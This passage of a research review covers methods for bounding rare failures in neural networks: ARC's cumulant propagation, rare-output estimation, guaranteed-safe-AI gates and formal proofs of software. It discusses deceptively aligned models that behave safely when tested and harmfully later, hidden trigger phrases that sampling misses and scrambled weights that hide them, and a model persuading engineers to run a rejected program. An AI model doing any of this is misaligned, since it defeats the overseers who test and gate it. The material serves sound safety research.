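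*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) states that its guarantee for a guardrail can fail if the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model changes, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the system. The paper tests an attack that tries many variations of a prompt until one works, but only as a diagnostic. Lumos programs can include an attacker who chooses each question based on the previous reply, but the resulting certificate doesn't cover attackers who use a different strategy.

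A model that can recognize evaluations could also act safely during them and harmfully afterwards, as Srivastava points out. Adding more attacks to the test distribution wouldn't help if the model uses some other clue to tell tests from real use, such as a feature of real conversations that rarely appears in tests.

A proof can sometimes account for part of what an attacker controls, as erase-and-check does for suffixes. The test distribution then has to cover only the harmful requests themselves, in every possible wording.

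## Estimating rare failures without sampling or proof

Sampling can't measure a failure rate far below one divided by the number of samples, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in every part of a network that it can't account for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a third approach, which uses a network's weights to calculate a best guess of how often the network fails, even if nobody has found a prompt that causes the failure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case, in which a model behaves well during training but has other goals and may act on them only in situations its developers never tested.

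### The presumption of independence

The approach goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). Mathematicians commonly treat two events as independent, and multiply their probabilities, when they know nothing about how the events are related. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² values of x up to N for which both are true.

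The same reasoning gives the same count for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. For x and x + 2, the known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by only about 30%. An estimate that presumes independence is therefore provisional, and it can change completely when someone notices that the events are related.

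Christiano and colleagues want to turn this habit into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a question and a list of arguments, each of which may point out some structure, and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no verdict until it has a complete proof, but a heuristic estimator always gives an answer and revises it with each new argument. In one of their examples, a small circuit with three random input bits outputs 1 when exactly one of two gates is on. Treating everything as independent, each gate is on with probability 3/8, so the estimate is

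(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64,

or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the gates share an input and tend to switch together. An argument that pointed out the shared input could correct the estimate.

This kind of reasoning can also estimate the probability that any bad input exists. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs, too many to check whether any produces all zeros. But if the outputs behave like independent random bits, each input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

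The estimator can use typical errors where a proof must use worst-case ones. In the earlier example of four 32 × 32 matrices with patternless entries, the worst case was about 181 times the typical size. But the estimate can be wrong, and no theorem limits its error for a particular network. Even a valid argument can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate is now further off. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who chooses arguments to mislead the estimator will usually succeed.

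### One layer of cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation applies the presumption of independence to a network one layer at a time. Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the covariances,

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y],

where E stands for the average. The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance. Third-order cumulants measure the part of a three-way average E[XYZ] that means and covariances don't explain, and so on for higher orders. For a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, all cumulants from the third order up are zero. The method tracks cumulants up to some order K and assumes that the rest are zero.

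Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The layer first computes the weighted sums

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. This step is exact because weighted sums change cumulants in a simple way.

The layer then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the result has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a variance of 0.341. The new covariance comes from a series in the old covariance c:

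c/4 + c²/(4π) + …

With c = 0.6, the first two terms give 0.179, and the exact value is 0.180. We now have the means and covariances of the layer's outputs r₁ and r₂ and can move on to the next layer.

Suppose the next layer computes y = r₁ − r₂ and applies ReLU again. Then y has mean 0 and variance 0.322. With K = 2, the method treats y as Gaussian and estimates the mean after ReLU as 0.227. The true mean is 0.178, so the estimate is 27% too high. The error arises because y isn't Gaussian. It is exactly zero 35% of the time, when r₁ and r₂ are both zero. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of nearly unrelated terms, which makes its distribution much closer to Gaussian, so dropping the higher cumulants causes less error.

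Tracking only some of the cumulants saves time but can give impossible answers. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If we don't track the covariance of X and Z, the method assumes it is zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, even though a square can't be negative. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have and knew of no estimator that had them all. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds another, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

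### Faster than sampling on random networks

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can beat sampling on wide random MLPs, which are plain feed-forward networks with random weights. The task is to estimate a network's average output over Gaussian inputs, given its weights. Let n now be the width, the number of units in each layer. One forward pass takes about n² operations, and sampling needs about 1/ε² passes to get a squared error of about ε². Sampling therefore takes O(n²/ε²) operations in total, where O( ) means "at most a constant times" as n grows.

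By the theorem, a version of cumulant propagation achieves a squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n/ε²), which is n times faster. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, and ε² of order at most 1/n². The error is averaged over random draws of the weights, so it could still be large on a particular network.

For a network of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/nᴷ. A table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, and much of the saving comes from storing such tables in compressed form. Wu and colleagues also had to handle cumulants with repeated units separately, because these don't shrink as the network gets wider. Without this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as width increased.

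The experiments used ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 and for the same number of operations, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling on networks with two hidden layers. On networks with four, they had 10 to 100 times less, and in some cases more than 100 times less. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in the current code, minor operations that barely affect the count take up most of the running time.

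The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, which outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. With this budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's error was below 30% for events as rare as about one in 570,000, and it outperformed every alternative tested until the events were as rare as about one in 57 million.

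### How far this is from a language model

The most important difference is that a language model's weights are trained. Training creates connections between units, which the presumption of independence ignores. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the weights became less random. ARC has also studied networks with one wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on them, because the largest cumulants may be of high order, but *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress with a different method.

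The inputs also differ, because a short formula describes Gaussian inputs but nobody has one for the prompts people write. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests learning the input distribution from samples while still analyzing the model through its weights. The justification is that training may have shaped the model to fool us, but the data was not shaped that way. That seems reasonable for prompts from ordinary users, but attackers choose prompts to cause failures.

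Accuracy gets worse with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n, so with K = 3, doubling the depth could make it eight times larger, though greater width would compensate. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and vectors of 768 entries, the same ratio as 4 layers at width 256, so depth alone might not be the main obstacle. But GPT-2 also has attention, and in 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still listed even random transformers as a possible future project. A public contest that ARC runs with the company AIcrowd is also about random MLPs.

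### Rare outputs of small trained transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested less ambitious methods on three trained transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top prediction on prompts drawn from one of eight distributions, in which every token is independent of the others. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion, and measured the true rates with 2³², or about 4.3 billion, samples. Each method could use only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion event even once.

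One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the target token and then corrects for the search. If the search makes a prompt 1,000 times more common than it normally is, each success on that prompt is given a weight of 1/1,000. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each of the model's final vectors into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. It treats the two as independent and combines every such part with every remainder, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. Importance sampling did best overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

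However, searching for prompts can't always work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

In a later study of the same three transformers, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ranked the methods differently. Importance sampling often found no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Without this adjustment, QLD performed best among the older methods, although it overestimated the rarest events.

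Parulekar and Liu's method starts with a population of internal vectors. It repeatedly discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. For example, if half survive each of 30 rounds, the estimate is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. The random moves follow a distribution that is fitted to vectors from ordinary samples and treats the coordinates as independent after a rescaling.

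This method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. QLD did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates. Across the methods, the typical scatter ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds and that nobody has tested the method on models of modern size. Some of the vectors it finds may not correspond to any text. There seems to be no estimate yet for a trained transformer that, like cumulant propagation, uses no samples.

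### The conjecture about matching sampling

ARC's goal of matching the accuracy of sampling rests on a conjecture by Eric Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, the matching sampling principle. According to the principle, there is an estimator for every architecture, and a short explanation for every choice of weights, that together satisfy

average squared error ≤ (variance of the output) / N

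within the time of about N forward passes. This is the accuracy of N random samples. The average is over many related questions about the network, since otherwise the "explanation" could simply state the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term with no formal definition yet. Roughly, this means it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose its initial estimate of the average output is zero, and the output is then 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, out of 2ᵐ possible m-bit inputs. The estimate should rise only to 100/2ᵐ, because the tests count as evidence only about those 100 inputs. Concluding that the output is always 1 would require an explanation of why.

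The argument for the principle is that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when independence would predict 50%. The cause may be a correlation that an explanation can describe. Or the output may depend on only 10 of the bits, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. Either way, the estimator would do no worse than sampling. The principle is closely related to the no-coincidence conjecture and is also unproved. Wu and colleagues call it bold because it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

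Even if the principle is true, it guarantees little about rare failures. If a failure has probability p, the output's variance is about p, and the allowed squared error is about p/N. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller than p/N whenever p is below 1/N. So an estimator could satisfy the principle and still return zero for every failure too rare to appear in the sample. ARC hopes that an estimator that always matches sampling would do much better on highly structured networks. For example, if a failure requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, about three million samples are enough to estimate its probability as 10⁻¹⁸.

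### Would the estimate notice a hidden trigger?

In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A simpler case is a model that misbehaves only when the prompt ends with a particular five-token phrase. If tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, this happens with probability 10⁻²⁵, so sampling will almost certainly never find it.

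Suppose the model detects the phrase with five signals, one for each token. Each signal is 1 if its token is correct and 0 otherwise, and another unit fires if their sum exceeds 4.5. Cumulant propagation with K = 2 keeps only the sum's mean and its variance, which is about 0.00005. It treats the sum as Gaussian, which puts 4.5 about 636 standard deviations above the mean, and it estimates the probability of misbehavior as roughly 10⁻⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰. Adding a few more cumulants wouldn't fix this, because the cumulants grow with their order and the method discards the largest ones. For a signal that is on with probability p, the cumulant of order k is about p^(1 − k/2) after rescaling the variance to 1. With p = 10⁻⁵, the third is about 300 and the fourth about 100,000.

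The methods tested on small transformers would probably miss the trigger too. Both QLD and Parulekar and Liu's method start from vectors the model produced on ordinary samples, and those vectors may contain no information about a trigger that never fired.

An estimator whose explanation identifies the five signals and the unit that combines them would get the exact probability, 10⁻²⁵, by multiplying five factors of 10⁻⁵. Such a low probability shouldn't reassure anyone who expects attacks, because 10⁷⁵ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts end with the phrase.

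ARC proposes to search for input distributions with a high estimated probability of catastrophe and train the model to behave well on them. Fixing the prompt's last token to the correct one raises the estimate from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻²⁰. A developer could try all 100,000 tokens in that position, keep the one with the highest estimate, and move on to the next position. This would find the phrase after at most 500,000 estimates instead of 10²⁵ prompts. Sampling can't guide such a search because it would return zero for both 10⁻²⁵ and 10⁻²⁰.

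This shortcut fails if the model compares a hash of the phrase with a stored value, because getting one token right makes no difference to the estimate. The estimator could still indicate that a trigger probably exists if the explanation includes the comparison. Someone who deliberately scrambled the weights might be able to hide even that from anyone without a record of the training, such as a company that downloads a finished model.

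## Proving things about programs and actions instead of weights

A language model affects the world only through its outputs, such as replies, programs and commands to other software. If a trusted checker examined every output before it took effect, nobody would have to prove anything about the weights. The argument from the number of possible prompts therefore applies only if the network itself needs a guarantee.

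The amount of checking would then depend on how many outputs the model produces. A service that answers a billion requests a day would need a billion checks a day, far fewer than the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible prompts for GPT-2. The difficulty is that a program has to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most general version of this proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

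- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that applies as long as the world model is right.

The world model is necessary because many harms happen outside the computer. A verifier that has only the commands sent to a robot arm can prove that none exceeds a speed limit. To prove that the arm never hits anyone, it also needs a description of how the arm responds to commands and where people might stand.

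Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
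| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

They count only verifiers at level 8 or above as strong enough. At level 8, the verifier can stop at any time and report how much it has not yet covered, as when someone runs a small network on its inputs one by one. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. BEAVER computes bounds of this kind, but only for one prompt at a time.

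### Claims about weights and claims about outputs

The strongest guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe is a proof that a system meets its specification for all inputs, but their "system" includes the hardware and software around the AI. They also accept a proof about the AI's output in place of one about the AI, and say this would work even if nobody could interpret the network. They discuss ways to verify networks directly, but their proposal doesn't depend on those methods.

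Suppose a language model writes programs, and a small gate runs a program only if it comes with a proof of safety that a proof checker accepts. Then no prompt can make the system run a program without a checked proof, and a person can confirm this by verifying the gate's code. A jailbreak might get the model to write a malicious program, but it can't make a sound checker accept an invalid proof. This design is Feng and Stiller's trusted filter with a proof checker as the oracle.

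The gate also avoids part of the problem with worst-case hardness. Some safe programs may have no short proof of safety, but the gate can reject those and the model can generate a different program. As a result, some useful programs are rejected. Someone trying to verify a finished network has less freedom, because getting a different network means training again.

A gate protects only the channel it controls. If the model can also chat with the engineers who run the system, it might persuade one of them to run a rejected program by hand.

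### Replacing the network with code

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed removing the network from the finished product, or at least from the product's most important parts. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarize it, a network would first learn a task. Then an AI system would write ordinary code for the same task, or automated interpretability tools would extract the learned algorithm from the weights. The developer would prove that the code meets a specification and deploy the code instead of the network.

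For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, the extracted program would be a single line that is provably right on every input. It doesn't have to match the network, and shouldn't, since the typical network makes some errors.

This works because "the largest number" has a definition that doesn't mention the network. Nobody has such a definition of sarcasm, so the only exact specification for a network that detects it might be "the code gives the same answer as the network". Proving that would require covering every input to the network, which is the original problem. The same problem applies to the C-RASP programs of Jiang and colleagues.

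It is also unclear how much of a language model's ability would fit into verifiable code. Sorting and arithmetic fit, but people could write programs for those before neural networks existed. Extraction would be most valuable for tasks that people can specify but don't know how to program well.

### A property that a computer can check

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers often exploit violations of this rule to take over a computer. Take a program that copies a name from a file into a buffer with 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. The first byte of the file gives the length of the name:

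1. If the file is empty, stop.
2. Let L be the first byte, a number from 0 to 255.
3. If L is more than 16, or the file has fewer than L + 1 bytes, stop.
4. For i = 0, 1, …, L − 1, copy byte i + 1 of the file to position i of the buffer. (The first byte is byte 0.)

The proof needs only a few inequalities. Whenever step 4 writes to position i, we have 0 ≤ i ≤ L − 1 ≤ 15, so the position is inside the buffer. It reads byte number i + 1, which is at most L, and step 3 has checked that the file contains that byte. The proof covers every file, whatever its length. Without the first test in step 3, a file that starts with the number 17 and contains at least 18 bytes would make the program write one byte past the end of the buffer.

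The proof is short because the programmer included a test that makes the program safe, and the proof only has to cite it. The loop also treats every position the same way, so one argument covers all of them. Either training doesn't leave such tests in a network's weights, or nobody has found a reliable way to identify them.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Real programs are much longer, and until recently such proofs took experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs as part of Anthropic's work with Theorem, a company that specializes in formal methods.

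The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes (fuzzing). Each fuzz test calls a library through a particular entry point. Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into formal statements about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statements require the program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code).

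The project has all three components of guaranteed safe AI. The world model is a mathematical description of a computer with a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory, running one single-threaded program. The specification is the no-crash property. The verifier is the kernel of Rocq, a small program that checks each step of a proof.

The work took a few weeks. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both give the total length as 180 million lines. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines, which doesn't fit the other two accounts.

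OpenNET reports that the attempt to prove the property also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for them. A bug makes the desired statement false, so the point where a proof gets stuck often shows where the program goes wrong.

The guarantee covers only 239 entry points, so it doesn't apply to a program that calls one of these libraries in another way. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of bugs or cover programs that run several threads at once. Claude failed to find proofs for some of the targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those so that others can try.

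### Proof length and the number of prompts

There are more than 10^154,000,000 different files under 64 MB, while Kimi K3 accepts about 10^5,467,716 prompts. Each of Anthropic's proofs therefore covers a far larger domain than a proof about every Kimi K3 prompt would. As with the Luhn network, structure that permits a short proof matters more than the size of the domain.

Proofs that used to be too long to write are now practical. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an essay from April 2026, reports that an older proof, for the operating system kernel seL4, has about 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. The proofs for the 123 libraries have 180 million lines, 900 times as many, but the comparison is rough because machine-written proofs tend to be wordier.

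Similarly, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the language Lean. The work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, and the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents followed a simplified version of the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995, but no such proof is known for the safety of a language model.

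At that speed, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines a day. Suppose they had to prove something about a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and assume, very generously, that each prompt needed only one line. Covering every two-token prompt would take about 23 years, and every three-token prompt about 2.3 million years. Faster proof-writing might therefore let a case-by-case proof handle prompts a token or two longer, but not much longer than that.

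A proof would be more feasible if its length were proportional to the size of the network. At 33 lines per weight, the same ratio as the libraries' proofs have per machine instruction, a proof for GPT-2 Small's 124 million weights would have about 4 billion lines. That is only 23 times as long as the libraries' proofs, so a well-funded company could probably write it. But nobody knows whether a proof of this length exists for any interesting property of GPT-2. The compact proofs for small transformers suggest that compounding errors could make the proof's bound useless, and that adding lines would help only if they explained more of the weights.

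### What a checked proof takes for granted

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect even if the proof is far too long to read. In practice, the software around the checker is larger and sometimes has bugs.

The security company Trail of Bits describes one of them in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). When a user asked Lean for a one-byte piece of a text at an extremely large position, the operation's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the whole text. By combining the two answers, the company proved that an empty text equals a nonempty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. A Lean developer proposed a fix about 90 minutes after the company reported the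 problem. Anthropic's proof of the theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms and doesn't rely on compiled code in this way.

The model of the computer can be wrong, or it can describe a different computer from the one that runs the program. Most servers don't use RISC-V processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on 64-bit x86, which is much more common than RISC-V and harder to model. Like Anthropic's proofs, it concerns the machine code that the processor executes, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

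The specification is often the weakest part. A program satisfies the no-crash property if it exits immediately on every input, or if it deletes all the user's files and then exits normally. To exclude such programs, the specification has to describe what the program should do. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard, but most software has no such standard.

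Many software bugs break rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools can detect. For example, an online store might let a customer apply the same discount code twice. The program wouldn't crash, and a prover would find nothing wrong unless someone had specified that each code works only once.

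Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right models. They discuss a developer at Anthropic who had Claude formalize part of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a very good way to find bugs, though it doesn't establish that the code is correct. If an AI writes the program, the specification and the proof, someone still has to check that the specification is the one people wanted, because the AI could otherwise choose an easy property and prove that.

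### When the world model may be wrong

For software, the world model describes a computer, which engineers designed to behave predictably. The rest of the world is harder to describe. A proof that a drone's control software never commands a collision doesn't cover a broken propeller or a gust of wind if the model omits them. Even computers sometimes depart from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

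Skeptics argue that the gap can't be closed for the most worrying harms. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it could do in a human body and accurate data about that body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics.

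Their first reply is that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is safe in the model stays safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε equal to one in a million, this is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. One also has to know ε, which can usually be estimated only by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. An AI that searches hard for plans the verifier accepts may find the cases the model gets wrong, and an error rate measured in ordinary use would then be too low.

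They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must have a good model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof needs a model good enough to rule out every harmful outcome, while an attacker only has to find one plan that works. The AI's model could also exist only as weights that nobody can audit.

Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but doing so doesn't make the assumptions true. A guarantee about the physical world therefore still depends on assumptions that a proof about a program's arithmetic doesn't need.

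The most promising answer is to avoid detailed predictions where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model of human behavior can allow a set of actions, and that the verifier should then prove safety for each one. Suppose a self-driving car needs two seconds to stop, and the model assumes only that pedestrians move at up to three meters per second, in any direction. A pedestrian can then cover six meters before the car stops, so the car is safe if nobody is within six meters of its stopping path. The proof doesn't depend on why people step into the road. However, keeping this distance may make the car too cautious to drive down a busy street.

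The narrowest proposals seem the most realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that can't produce certain known pathogens. The synthesizer's software could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which is much easier than predicting what an arbitrary sequence would do, but a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would get through.

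### Advice to a user

Advice is a harder case than DNA. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen for back pain. A developer might start with a rule that the chatbot must never recommend a drug that a standard table lists as dangerous to combine with the user's other medicines. If the chatbot put the drug's name in a fixed field and the system had the user's list of medicines, an ordinary program could check every reply against this rule.

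The rule leaves out most of what makes the advice good or bad. The user may have forgotten to mention kidney disease, which can make ibuprofen dangerous. A reply in ordinary prose could also name a safe drug in the field and recommend a dangerous dose in the next sentence. Catching that would require another model to read the text, so the guarantee would again depend on a learned oracle.

The developer actually wants advice that doesn't harm the user. Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice from a chatbot as an example of a property that is very hard to formalize. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. But checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network's weights, which brings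 back the problem of understanding the weights.

Allowing for every possible human reaction, as in the car example, doesn't help either. A pedestrian can move only so far in two seconds, but a person who reads a message could do almost anything afterwards, so a verifier that had to prove safety for every reaction would reject nearly every reply.

Deception is difficult to specify even when the facts are simple. "This fund rose 40% last year" may be true, but it is misleading if the fund fell 60% the year before. A checker with a perfect table of facts would approve the sentence. Persuasion is also difficult to specify, because the same words can be reasonable encouragement for one reader and manipulation of another, so a specification would have to take into account what each reader already knows and wants.

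Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. This is partly right, since developers who train a chatbot on human ratings also depend on an imperfect measure of good advice. But a rough measure can improve a chatbot's average behavior, while a proof based on a rough measure guarantees only that the system satisfies that measure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a system under strong pressure to satisfy a proxy for harm will find outputs that satisfy the proxy but still cause harm.

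They also expect AI to help write specifications by suggesting candidates and finding cases where two candidates conflict. That could be quite useful for the drug table. It seems less likely to settle what counts as manipulation, because people themselves disagree about that.

A developer can always choose a specification that is stricter than necessary. For example, a medical chatbot that may only repeat answers from a list approved by pharmacists is easy to verify, and the proof covers every prompt. But the chatbot can't answer questions the pharmacists didn't foresee, and answering such questions is the main reason to use a language model.

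### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas may be a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that employed Dalrymple when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared. The program's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", similar to the gate for programs described above.

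Nora Ammann, the current program director and a co-author of that paper, revised the plan in May 2026 and gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training its own models to building tools for specification and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, and the program now aims to make society more resilient by improving the software and infrastructure it depends on.

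Cybersecurity comes first. An earlier program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that verified components such as seL4 could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the human work that verification required, which AI can now reduce. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the money therefore goes to tools that help people write and audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

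The program also aims to verify physical systems that contain neural networks, such as a controller for a power grid. Ammann doubts that a direct proof is always feasible and suggests neural certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic version is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases at every step until the system settles. Suppose a controller halves the error e in a room's temperature every minute. The function V(e) = e² then falls to a quarter of its value each minute, because (e/2)² = e²/4. This proves that the temperature approaches its target from any starting point. For a complicated system, an AI can train a network to serve as V, and a verifier must then check that V decreases throughout the relevant range.

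Such certificates are most practical when a moderate number of measurements, such as temperatures or voltages, can describe the system's state. No one has found a similarly small set of numbers that describes everything relevant about a conversation. Ammann's list of possible applications includes cryptographic software, medical devices, water treatment and clinical trials, but not the replies of a general-purpose chatbot.
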